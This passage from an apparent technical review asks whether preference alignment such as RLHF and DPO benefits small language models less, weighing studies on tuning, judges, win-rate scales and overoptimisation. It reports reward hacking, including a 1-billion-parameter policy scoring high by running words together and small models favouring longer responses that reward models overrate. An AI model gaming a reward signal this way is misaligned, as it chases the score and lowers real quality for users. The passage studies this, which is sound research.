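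Their results for the smallest policy show that the reward model also affects the gain. When they sampled four responses per prompt, the policy's average score on the three tests rose by about 2.8 points with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and 4.5 points with a better, 32-billion-parameter one.

This is the strongest evidence that larger models can gain less, but it has limits as evidence about small models:

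- The smallest policy had 9 billion parameters, three times the upper limit for a small model here. The study cannot show whether the trend continues below that.
- All three tests have right answers. On AlignBench, a test of chat quality, the 9-billion-parameter policy did better with the smaller reward model, so more capable reward models do not always create more headroom for preferences. The study gives no comparison of chat gains across policy sizes.
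- Hou and colleagues publish scores before and after training only for the smallest policy. If the largest one started much higher, a smaller gain in points could reflect an equal improvement. Multiplying the odds of a right answer by 1.25 raises a score of 48% by 5.6 points but a score of 80% by only 3.3.

### Reward models that grow with the policy

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite trend in much smaller models. The study reproduced an early OpenAI experiment in which models learn to summarise Reddit posts. It trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters through SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, with four random seeds for each size. GPT-3.5 then compared each model's summaries with summaries written by people.

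Huang and colleagues report that the gains in quality grew with model size. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the human ones nearly 80% of the time. Two of the four runs at 1 billion parameters won less than 20% of their comparisons. Those two policies were clearly overoptimised. They had drifted far from their SFT checkpoints and received high rewards for running words together without spaces.

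This is weaker evidence against the headroom argument than it looks, because each policy had a reward model of its own size, and the small policy's was worse. The first row of the table shows how often each reward model agreed with human choices in the validation data, and the second shows how often it agreed with GPT-3.5, the judge in the final test.

| Agreement of the reward model | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
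|---|---|---|---|
| With human choices | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| With GPT-3.5 | just under 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

The 1-billion-parameter reward model disagreed with the final judge more often than it agreed, so even a very capable policy might have done badly when trained against it. Training a small policy against the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model would have shown how much of the difference came from the policy itself, but the study did not do this. All the runs also used the same learning rate, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

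The win rates also include whatever advantage the larger models already had after SFT. Huang and colleagues controlled for length and found that the models beat their SFT versions after reinforcement learning, but they do not give figures for the gain at each size.

### High win rates for very small models

The highest win rates for very small models come from *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, which tests variants of DPO that use ratings as well as preferences. One variant, RDPO, replaces the DPO loss for a pair with

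$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,u(y_w)-\beta\,u(y_l)-\tfrac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g\Big)$$

where $g$ is the difference between the two responses' ratings and a smaller $\beta_1$ places more trust in the ratings. A pair with a large difference in ratings now demands a larger shift in the model. If $g$ is 2 and $\beta_1$ is 0.1, the difference between the two log-ratios has to reach 20 before the loss falls to 0.69, the level at which ordinary DPO starts.

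The researchers trained SmolLM2 models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. At all three sizes, the model trained with RDPO won more than 90% of comparisons with its starting version. According to the paper, such models can reach higher win rates than those with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the benefit of ratings is more visible at the smaller scale. The finding about ratings fits the view that a coarse training signal holds back small models in particular.

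However, the small models appear to have started as base models, while the larger ones had already gone through SFT. A base model may fail to answer a question at all, so it is easy to beat. Much of the small models' gain could come from learning to follow instructions, which the larger models had learned before the experiment. The researchers also retuned the settings for the small models and picked the training epoch with the highest win rate, which biases the results upward.

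A win rate over the starting model can also rank model sizes differently from a judged score, even when every model has been through SFT. A weak model can often beat its starting version and still be far from good. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, after DPO on all pairs, Pythia-410M beat its SFT version more often than Pythia-2.8B beat its own, yet the smaller model's judged score rose by less than half as much.

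### Scores after each stage in OLMo 2 and Tülu 3

Developers of open models sometimes publish scores after every stage of training, which makes it possible to isolate the effect of DPO. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published such scores for two model families. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) starts from Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applies nearly the same recipe to Ai2's own base models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Both use SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The preference pairs include responses from Ai2's own SFT models and from other models.

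In published average scores, the gain from DPO rises with model size for OLMo 2 but falls for Tülu 3. The OLMo 2 models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, gained 3.7, 4.5, 5.4 and 7.1 points. The Tülu 3 models, from 8 to 405 billion, gained 4.1, 3.6 and 2.1.

These averages cover different tests, so the next table uses only the eight that were run on all seven models. They are AlpacaEval, MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, BigBenchHard (reasoning), PopQA (factual recall), a set of safety tests and IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions such as a required number of paragraphs. The last column shows each model's gap to the largest model in its family before and after DPO. All differences come from unrounded averages.

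| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Gain | Distance to largest sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 36.7 | 40.6 | +3.9 | 23.2 → 26.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 50.7 | 55.4 | +4.6 | 9.1 → 11.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 54.7 | 60.6 | +5.9 | 5.1 → 6.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 59.8 | 67.1 | +7.3 | – |
| Tülu 3 8B | 56.4 | 61.9 | +5.5 | 16.8 → 13.8 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 69.7 | 73.9 | +4.2 | 3.5 → 1.7 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 73.2 | 75.7 | +2.5 | – |

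The trends in OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 remain opposite when both are scored on the same tests. DPO widened the gap between the smaller models and the largest one in OLMo 2 and narrowed it in Tülu 3.

A large part of the OLMo 2 trend comes from AlpacaEval, the only one of the eight tests in which a judge compares responses. The table below shows AlpacaEval separately from the other seven tests. It gives length-corrected win rates in per cent and converts the change into Elo points with the formula that links ratings to win rates. The conversion is rough because the length correction alters the win rates and the instructions differ in difficulty.

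| Model | AlpacaEval after SFT | AlpacaEval after DPO | Gain in points | Gain in Elo, about | Average gain on the other seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2.4 | 9.5 | +7.1 | 250 | +3.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10.2 | 27.9 | +17.7 | 210 | +2.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 11.5 | 38.3 | +26.8 | 270 | +2.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 16.9 | 44.1 | +27.2 | 240 | +4.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 12.4 | 33.5 | +21.1 | 220 | +3.3 |
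| Tülu 3 70B | 26.3 | 49.6 | +23.3 | 180 | +1.5 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 30.4 | 49.8 | +19.4 | 140 | 0.0 |

The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained almost four times as many percentage points on AlpacaEval as the 1-billion one, but the two gained about the same number of Elo points. The small model's win rate started so close to zero that even a fourfold increase in its odds of winning added only seven percentage points. In Bai and colleagues' study, Elo ratings based on crowdworkers' judgments also rose about equally at every model size. The claim that small models gain less in judged quality can therefore depend on whether a study reports win rates against a strong opponent or Elo ratings.

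On the other seven tests, the 1-billion-parameter model gained more than the 7- and 13-billion models did. Most of this came from IFEval, where it already scored 50.5% and rose 16.6 points to 67.1%. The larger OLMo 2 models gained between 6 and 12 points there. On MATH, where the 1-billion model started at only 13.2%, it gained 0.9 points, while the 32-billion model started at 35.9% and gained 10.9.

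The 1-billion-parameter model could still learn mathematics despite its poor result on MATH. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the final stage, raised its score from 14.1% to 20.7%. That stage also raised its overall average in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* by 2.1 points, compared with 0 to 1.4 for the larger models. Counting from SFT, its average rose by 5.8 points, compared with 5.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model. A different training signal therefore produced part of the improvement that DPO had not.

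The declining gains in Tülu 3 partly reflect how well the larger models did after SFT. The 70B and 405B models already solved more than 90% of GSM8K, and DPO added only 2.4 and 0.6 points. The decline on AlpacaEval needs another explanation, because the gains also shrink when measured in Elo. Both models ended with win rates of almost 50% against GPT-4 Turbo. Perhaps the preference data contained few responses that were much better than what these models could already write.

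Neither family provides a controlled experiment. Each size had its own preference data, and the developers chose settings separately for several sizes. The 1- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models also used a slightly newer SFT dataset than the two in between. For the 405-billion-parameter model, Lambert and colleagues used different numbers of solved examples in some of the prompts. The comparisons still improve on most of the earlier evidence because they measure each model against its own SFT checkpoint, after training meant to suit that model.

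### Starting level and size

The results from the two families are more consistent when the models are ordered by starting score instead of size. Across the seven models, the average gain rises from 3.9 points at a starting score of 36.7 to 7.3 points at 59.8, then falls to 2.5 points at 73.2. OLMo 2 13B and Tülu 3 8B had similar starting scores and gained similar amounts, despite their different sizes and base models. The variance formula predicts roughly this pattern.

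If gains from alignment rise and then fall as the starting model improves, that could also reconcile much of the conflicting research. Gao and colleagues compared models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, and Ethayarajh and colleagues used base models from 2022 and 2023, which were weak for their size. Both sets of models would fall in the range where a better starting model gains more. The policies that Hou and colleagues trained started at 9 billion parameters and came from a newer family, as did the Tülu 3 models, so they could lie past the peak. Both camps would then have reported real trends that don't hold for all sizes.

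The evidence for a single peak is thin, however. The largest OLMo 2 model has the highest gain, and the whole decline comes from Tülu 3, so a difference between the model families could produce the same shape. The peak's position would also vary by task, as the 1-billion-parameter model's results on IFEval and MATH suggest.

Having room to improve its score also doesn't guarantee that a model will improve. The 500-million-parameter model in Gao and colleagues' study had the lowest starting score of their small models, yet it gained nothing from DPO.

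Models that start with similar scores can also gain different amounts. After SFT, the three models of Ouyang and colleagues gave true and informative answers to between 25% and 27% of the TruthfulQA questions when the prompt lacked the instruction about certainty. They had almost the same room to improve, but plain RLHF raised the largest model's score by nearly twice as much as the smallest one's. The largest model probably knew more of the true answers, so RLHF had more to select from. When the prompt included the instruction, the smallest model gained most, so this comparison doesn't show that larger models generally gain more.

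## Whether the difference survives tuning and measuring each size properly

The explanations so far all assume that preference alignment helps small models less. Two ordinary mistakes could produce the same numbers, and either would be much easier to fix than a shortage of parameters. Researchers may have trained small models with settings that suit larger ones, or measured the results on a scale where a small model's gain barely shows.

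The two settings that matter most in DPO are the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters, and beta, the weight of the drift penalty. This section gives learning rates in millionths, so a rate of 4 means 0.000004.

### The Qwen3 settings study

The most thorough test of these settings is *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, from October 2026. The researchers gave Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters the same SFT on about 1.9 million examples, then ran DPO from each SFT checkpoint on 258,622 preference pairs. They tested the same nine combinations of learning rate (1, 2 and 4) and beta (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04) at every size, then added settings that looked promising for a particular size, for a total of 10 to 18 per model.

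They scored the results on eleven benchmarks. Four of them measure chat quality: Elo ratings, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and length-corrected AlpacaEval. The other seven have fixed answers or automatic checks and cover science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following. Two judge models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, independently graded the same chat answers.

At 4 billion parameters, DPO with the best settings raised the model's rating by 176 Elo points over its SFT checkpoint, which means it would win 73% of matches against it. The worst settings scored about 295 points lower than the best, roughly 119 points below the SFT checkpoint, with a 34% chance of beating it. The model, data and method were the same throughout, so one team could have reported a large gain from DPO and another a clear loss.

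The differences between model sizes in earlier work are often smaller than that. In the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 families, DPO added 140 to 270 Elo points on AlpacaEval, a range of about 130. The comparison is rough because the opponents and judges differ, but it suggests that poorly chosen settings could easily create or hide a difference of this size.

The paper reports the Elo gain over SFT only for the 4-billion-parameter model. Its combined scores can't show whether larger models gained more, because the researchers standardised them within each size. A score of 1 means one standard deviation better than the average setting for that model. The scores the researchers released should be more useful, because the Arena-Hard and MT-Bench results are win rates against each model's own SFT checkpoint. The paper uses these win rates only to rank settings, but comparing the best of them across sizes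 would directly test whether tuned small models gain less.

### Which settings suit which size

The table shows the best setting the researchers found for each model, as a learning rate followed by a beta.

| Model | Settings tried | Best on chat benchmarks | Best on fixed benchmarks | Best on all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10 | 8, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 4, 0.01 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 4, 0.02 | 8, 0.01 | 8, 0.01 |
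| Qwen3-4B | 18 | 0.4, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15 | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 1, 0.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17 | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.02 | 0.4, 0.01 |

On all eleven benchmarks together, the best learning rate was higher for the model with 1.7 billion parameters than for the one with 0.6 billion, then fell for larger models. A curve fitted to the chat scores has the same shape, but the best single chat result at 0.6 billion came from a higher rate than the best one at 1.7 billion. It is therefore uncertain which of the two smallest models works best with a higher rate. It is much clearer that both work best with higher rates than the larger models do, since their best rates on chat were 10 to 20 times as high.

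The researchers also ranked the nine shared settings by how well they worked on chat for each model. They compared these rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.70 between the two smallest models and between 0.48 and 0.82 among the three largest. It was negative for every pairing of a small model with a larger one, from −0.72 to −0.13, so settings that worked well for the larger models tended to rank lower for the small ones.

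Closeness in size did not reliably predict which settings would work either. On all eleven benchmarks, both small models did best with a rate of 4 and a beta of 0.01, out of the nine shared settings. That combination was almost the worst of the nine at 4 billion parameters, but at 8 billion its score was only 29% of the way from the best to the worst.

A rate of 0.4 was best on chat for all three larger models, but the study tested nothing below 1 on the two small ones. It therefore did not test the mistake that would hurt small models most, which is training them at the rate that works best for larger models. A small model trained at 0.4 would presumably change too little, but these results don't show how much of its gain it would lose.

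The February 2026 paper *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* also reports retuning every method for its SmolLM2 models, because the best settings at 7 to 8 billion parameters "can be very different" from those at smaller sizes. For example, its RDPO method has a setting, $\beta_1$, for how much to trust the ratings. The best value found was 0.1 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.005 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Values close to 0.005 barely helped the larger model. At 0.008, its AlpacaEval score was 15.2%, compared with 15.1% before training and 23.4% at the best value.

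But the trend with size may depend on the data. When the Qwen3 researchers repeated the nine shared settings on UltraFeedback, all five models scored best on the eleven benchmarks with the highest rate, 4, and four of them scored best with the highest beta, 0.04. The best setting for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models on the first dataset was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. One possible reason is that a pass through UltraFeedback has only about 469 updates, compared with 2,031 for the other dataset, so each update has to change the model more.

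Many of the studies discussed earlier used UltraFeedback, and with that data, one shared setting would have suited most of the Qwen3 models. Using the same settings at every size therefore does not always put small models at a disadvantage.

The evidence from Llama is limited but agrees with the main Qwen3 result. On chat, the best rate fell from 4 at 1 billion parameters to 2 at 3 billion and 1 at 8 billion. However, the 8-billion-parameter model comes from a different Llama release, and the best rates for the smallest and largest models were at the edges of the range tested.

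### Why learning rate and beta need joint tuning

A low beta permits a model to drift further from its reference, but it also makes the updates smaller. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows this from the DPO loss. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The strength with which the loss pushes $\Delta$ upwards is

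$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

At the start, $\Delta$ is 0 and the push is $\beta/2$, so halving beta halves the first update. Now suppose that training effectively stops once the push falls below some small value $\tau$, because noise dominates or the run ends. Setting the push equal to $\tau$ and solving gives the final difference:

$$\Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\Big)$$

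If beta is less than $2\tau$, the push is too weak from the start and the model hardly changes. With $\tau$ at 0.0006, close to Kruzhilov's estimate for one set of runs, the formula gives these values.

| Beta | Final difference between log-ratios |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 424 |
| 0.003 | 462 |
| 0.01 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 51 |

The formula is idealised, but experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model roughly reproduced its shape. Drift per token reached 0.83 with a beta of 0.002 and 0.54 with a beta of 0.01, while at much smaller betas the model stayed close to its reference.

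A researcher who lowers beta to give a small model more freedom may therefore just slow its training, unless they also raise the learning rate. The effect is strongest with the simplest training algorithm. AdamW, which the Qwen3 settings study used, rescales its updates and hides much of the effect except at very low betas. Kruzhilov's main experiments also cover only one model size, so they explain why beta and the learning rate interact but not why small models would work better with different values.

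The same analysis shows why the DPO loss is a poor guide to the best setting. The loss depends only on the product of beta and $\Delta$, so two runs can have nearly the same loss even though one model has drifted several times as far as the other. In the Qwen3 study, picking the setting with the lowest loss on held-out pairs gave poor results at every size. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, this method chose the setting that did worst of all ten on chat. So even when researchers report tuning a small model, they may have used a bad setting.

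Better tuning would not have taken much computing time. After 30% of training, the ranking of settings on the eleven benchmarks already correlated with the final ranking at 0.85 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.90 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The ten DPO runs at 0.6 billion parameters took 234 hours in total on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 2,809 hours for the 17 runs at 14 billion.

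### Settings in studies that found smaller gains

Ethayarajh and colleagues, who found almost no gain over SFT in models with up to 7 billion parameters, did not tune the shared settings for each model size. They trained models from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters with the default DPO learning rate, which they give as 0.5 for models with about 8 billion. This rate is close to the best chat rate for the larger Qwen3 models, but 8 to 16 times lower than the best rates for the two small ones. The smallest Pythia models may therefore have changed too little in training, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different training algorithms, datasets and batch sizes.

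Their advice to use lower learning rates for smaller models is the opposite of the Qwen3 trend. Their table of recommended settings doesn't support this advice, since it lists a rate of 5 for both the 3-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models. Those settings are for KTO, which they say needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO does.

The comparison by Gao and colleagues of models from 500 million to 7 billion parameters is harder to assess. The main text gives a DPO recipe only for the teachers: a beta of 0.05, a learning rate of 0.5, batches of 128 pairs and two passes through the data. If the small models were trained the same way, they would have received only about 110 updates on DPO-MIX-7K. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, a crude measure of how much training a model received, would then be about 55, compared with nearly 1,900 for the best 0.6-billion-parameter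 run on UltraFeedback in the Qwen3 study.

Too little training could explain why the 500-million-parameter model's MT-Bench score hardly changed. It explains the LLaMA-3.2-1B result less well, since that model's AlpacaEval win rate clearly rose on one dataset. Gao and colleagues also used a reward model to pick the best checkpoint from each run. This reduces the harm from training for too long, but it doesn't help if the learning rate was too low throughout the run.

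The next table compares the treatment of settings in seven studies.

| Study | Parameters | Settings for the smaller models | Gain from alignment as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | 1.4–30 billion | Same as for the larger ones | Rises |
| Huang and colleagues | 1–6.9 billion | Same learning rate | Rises |
| Galatolo and Beloucif | 0.6–14 billion | Same learning rate | Rises |
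| Gao and colleagues | 0.5–7 billion | Not given in the main text | Rises in the headline figures |
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious* | 1–32 billion | Chosen separately for several sizes | Rises in average score, about level in Elo |
| Lambert and colleagues (Tülu 3) | 8–405 billion | Chosen separately for several sizes | Falls |
| *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* | 0.135–8 billion | Retuned | Falls, but the small models had less earlier training |

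The gain rises with size in all three studies known to have used one learning rate throughout, but shows no consistent trend in the three that adjusted their settings. We would expect this if shared settings caused part of the difference, but the studies also differ in other ways. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 use newer base models and far more careful preference data than Ethayarajh and colleagues did, and Tülu 3 has no small models.

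### Judges disagree about the smallest model

Even a well-tuned small model may appear to gain little if the judge cannot reliably tell its better answers from its worse ones. The Qwen3 study compared how its two judges ranked the nine shared settings. The first column combines the four chat benchmarks, and the others show each one separately.

| Model | Chat combined | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Elo |
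|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.27 | 0.53 | −0.17 | 0.27 | −0.73 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The judges largely agreed about which settings were best at 1.7 billion parameters and above, but not at 0.6 billion. With only nine settings, a correlation of −0.27 can easily arise between unrelated rankings, so it does not show that the judges ranked the settings in opposite ways. The −0.73 for Elo is harder to attribute to chance. Only one setting was in both judges' top five by Elo.

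The researchers suggest that the 0.6-billion-parameter model's answers may have been too similar for the judges to tell apart. If so, the choice of setting may matter less at this size than at 4 billion parameters, which would weaken the case that bad settings explain small gains. But the judges could also have missed real differences. A weak model's answers may all contain serious errors, and a judge choosing between two bad answers may decide by length or style.

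These correlations concern the ranking of settings, not the gain over SFT. The judges could disagree about which of the nine settings is best and still agree that all nine improved the model. But the best setting for a very small model does depend on the judge, so a study of such models should check its conclusion with a second one.

Larger models have measurement problems too. For Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval's ranking of the nine settings had weak negative correlations (−0.42 to −0.17) with the rankings from the other three chat benchmarks, which agreed closely with one another. The researchers suspect that AlpacaEval's results are more easily distorted because its judge outputs a single token with no explanation, but they did not test this.

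### How a strong opponent hides a gain

A small model's gain can also almost disappear when it is compared with a much stronger opponent. The table shows how a gain of 100 Elo points changes a model's win rate, based on the formula that links the two. The last column gives the extra wins in 805 comparisons, the number in AlpacaEval, counting each verdict as a win or a loss.

| Opponent's lead before training | Win rate before | Win rate after | Change in points | Extra wins in 805 |
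|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 64.0% | +14.0 | 113 |
| 200 | 24.0% | 36.0% | +12.0 | 96 |
| 400 | 9.1% | 15.1% | +6.0 | 48 |
| 800 | 1.0% | 1.7% | +0.8 | 6 |

The improvement is the same size in every row. It is obvious against an equal opponent, but against one 800 points stronger, the model goes from about 8 wins to 14, a difference that could be due to chance. To detect the gain at the usual threshold of two standard errors, a study would need roughly 100 comparisons with the equal opponent and 1,900 with the stronger one.

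Converting win rates back into Elo points removes the distortion in principle, but when a win rate is near zero, a small error in it causes a large error in the rating. The Qwen3 study counts a tie or an unreadable verdict as half a win for each side. Suppose 1% of verdicts are unreadable. Against the strong opponent, the model's win rate before training then rises from 1.0% to 1.5%, which overstates its rating by about 70 points. The rating is overstated by less after training, so a true gain of 100 points is measured as only 73. Against an equal opponent, the same unreadable verdicts would barely change the result.

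Two of the studies that found smaller gains for small models, one by Ethayarajh and colleagues and the other by Huang and colleagues, compared models of every size with the same reference texts. A given improvement in quality would therefore have added fewer percentage points to the win rate of a small model that rarely won than to the win rate of a model near 50%.

This effect is large only when win rates are very low, though, and it cannot explain the whole difference. It does not affect the comparison by Gao and colleagues, which used opponents of the same size on AlpacaEval and scores rather than win rates on MT-Bench. It also would not make a large improvement look like no gain. At a starting win rate of 20%, a gain of 100 Elo points would still add about 11 percentage points.

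### Why tuning may not remove the difference

No study has yet shown that the difference between sizes disappears when each model has its own settings. Tuning usually helps large models too. If better settings raise a small model's gain and a large model's gain by 50 Elo points each, the difference between them stays the same. Shared settings can explain the difference only if they hurt small models more, and the published Qwen3 results do not show whether they do.

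The Qwen3 study also trained each model only once per setting. Some of the differences between settings may come from the random order of the data, and a second run could change which setting looks best. The researchers tried fewer settings on the two smallest models than on the others. The smallest models often did best at the highest rate tested, 8, which was combined with only one beta. They might have done better at even higher rates, so even this study may have tuned them less well than the large ones.

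Picking the best of many settings also inflates the measured gain. Suppose ten settings are equally good and random error shifts each measured win rate by a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the figure Yao and colleagues found for their half-billion-parameter model. The setting with the highest score will then appear, on average, 2.6 points better than it is. With 18 settings, the average overestimate is 3.1 points. A fair comparison would use one set of questions to choose the setting and another to measure the gain.

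Results from one model family may not carry over to others. In the Qwen3 study, the nine settings ranked similarly for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B on all eleven benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.67. For Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B the correlation was −0.67, so settings that suited one tended not to suit the other. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) applied the same range of betas to three models with about 7 billion parameters each. As beta varied, Mistral-7B changed abruptly, LLaMA-2-7B changed in only some of its abilities, and Qwen-1.5-7B changed gradually. Comparing models at the same beta can therefore be unfair even when they are the same size. This could affect the comparison by Gao and colleagues, which includes both Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B.

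OLMo 2 comes closest to tuning and measuring each size properly, since its developers adjusted the settings for several sizes and published scores before and after DPO. Its smallest and largest models gained about the same Elo on AlpacaEval, but the smallest still gained far less on MATH, where scores can't be distorted by comparison with another model.

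## Whether small models are damaged sooner by the same training

A model may gain little from preference alignment because it hardly learned the preferences, or because it changed a great deal, improving at first and then getting worse. Testing only at the end of training does not distinguish these cases, because the score ends up near its starting point in both. The difference matters in practice because the model needs more training in the first case and less in the second.

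### How quality rises and falls

The second history is overoptimisation, which the 2025 book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines as training in which the reward model's score keeps improving while actual quality eventually gets worse. This can happen because a reward model only approximates human judgement. Early in training, the responses it scores highly are mostly better. Later, the policy (the model being trained) increasingly finds responses that the reward model overrates, such as needlessly long ones.

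Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that a simple formula describes the gain in true quality during reinforcement learning:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The constant $a$ reflects how much the policy improves at first, and $b$ reflects how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. Quality peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level when the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

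The table shows an invented case with $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, in which the reward model's score rises by one for each unit of $d$.

| Divergence from the starting model | Gain in the reward model's score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.8 |

Small changes in $b$ move the peak a lot. If $b$ were 0.3, quality would peak at a divergence of 106 instead of 20, and its peak value would be 3.1 instead of 1.8. If the same training damages small models sooner, their quality should peak at a smaller divergence.

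### One reward model, two policies

Tracing such a curve with human judges would take an enormous number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then trained policies against a proxy and used the gold model only to measure the results.

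To test policy size, the researchers trained GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, with no drift penalty. The smaller policy gained more between its start and its peak. Both policies peaked, and began to overoptimise, at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy score and gold score was almost the same too. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

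Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that they tried only two policy sizes, and they mostly used default training settings. Some later work treats the result as settled. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for example, cites it to justify its own choice of policy.

Whether small models are damaged sooner also depends on whether one counts training steps or divergence from the starting model. Quality peaked at the same divergence for both policies, but the 6-billion-parameter policy drifted less than the smaller one over the same number of steps, so the smaller one reached the peak in fewer steps. A developer who trains both for the same number of steps could therefore damage the small model while stopping the large one near its best.

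The size of the reward model made a clearer difference. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, $a$ stayed about the same for all the proxies, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger reward models delayed the peak and raised it. Bai and colleagues trained separate reward models on two halves of their data, then optimised policies against one and scored them with the other. They also found that larger reward models were more robust to this optimisation, although the policy grew along with the reward model in their experiment.

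### DPO on three sizes of Pythia

DPO results look much worse for small models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. After SFT, they trained each size with DPO and two related methods, SLiC and IPO. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the two responses instead of an ever larger one. They tried seven strengths of the drift penalty and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset.

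Win rates rose and then fell as divergence increased, and the 2022 formula fitted them well. Under the same penalties, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the others, showed signs of overoptimisation "almost immediately" and performed far worse. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimisation and, with IPO, showed little or none.

The smallest model does seem to have peaked earliest in terms of divergence, but the evidence that it peaked earliest in training time is weaker. The researchers tested only a few checkpoints in the single pass through the data, and win rates at all three sizes tended to fall after the first quarter of that pass, or about 180 updates. The smallest model may have peaked earlier within that quarter, but the checkpoints were too far apart to show it.

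All three sizes also used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, so part of the reason could be that this rate suited the larger models better. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the same rate on their Pythia models, and the smallest of those may have changed too little. That is less likely here, because the 1-billion-parameter model drifted a lot.

The small model changed a lot but improved little, and part of what it learned was to favor longer responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that length alone predicted a response's log-ratio far better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the other two. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on the simplest feature that separates chosen from rejected responses. This is a version of the representation claim, and it falls between the two histories above. A model that learns to favor longer summaries has found a real pattern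 in its training pairs, but acting on it more and more strongly produces worse summaries. However, reliance on length also grew at every model size when the drift penalty was strong, so parameter count alone does not explain it.

### Small policy or small reward model?

The two studies may not conflict. DPO uses the policy's own log-ratio, multiplied by beta, in place of a separate reward model, so shrinking the policy also shrinks the reward model. In the 2022 experiment, only the policy shrank. Both results follow if the size of the reward model largely determines when quality peaks.

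Some of the RLHF evidence fits this. Huang and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter policies, which learned to run words together, against a poor reward model of the same size. When Hou and colleagues varied only the size of the policy, smaller policies gained more.

But ordinary DPO also trains on fixed pairs instead of the model's latest responses, which could matter just as much. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give a simple example of the problem this can cause. Suppose one pair ranks response A above B and another ranks B above A. The loss is lowest when the model treats the two equally. It is just as low if the model gives each a probability of 50% as if it gives both almost none and writes a third response that nobody has judged.

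Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) come closest to separating the effects of policy size and reward-model size in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. In their online version of DPO, the policy writes two new stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and the policy trains on that choice. They measured quality with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge trained on Reddit votes.

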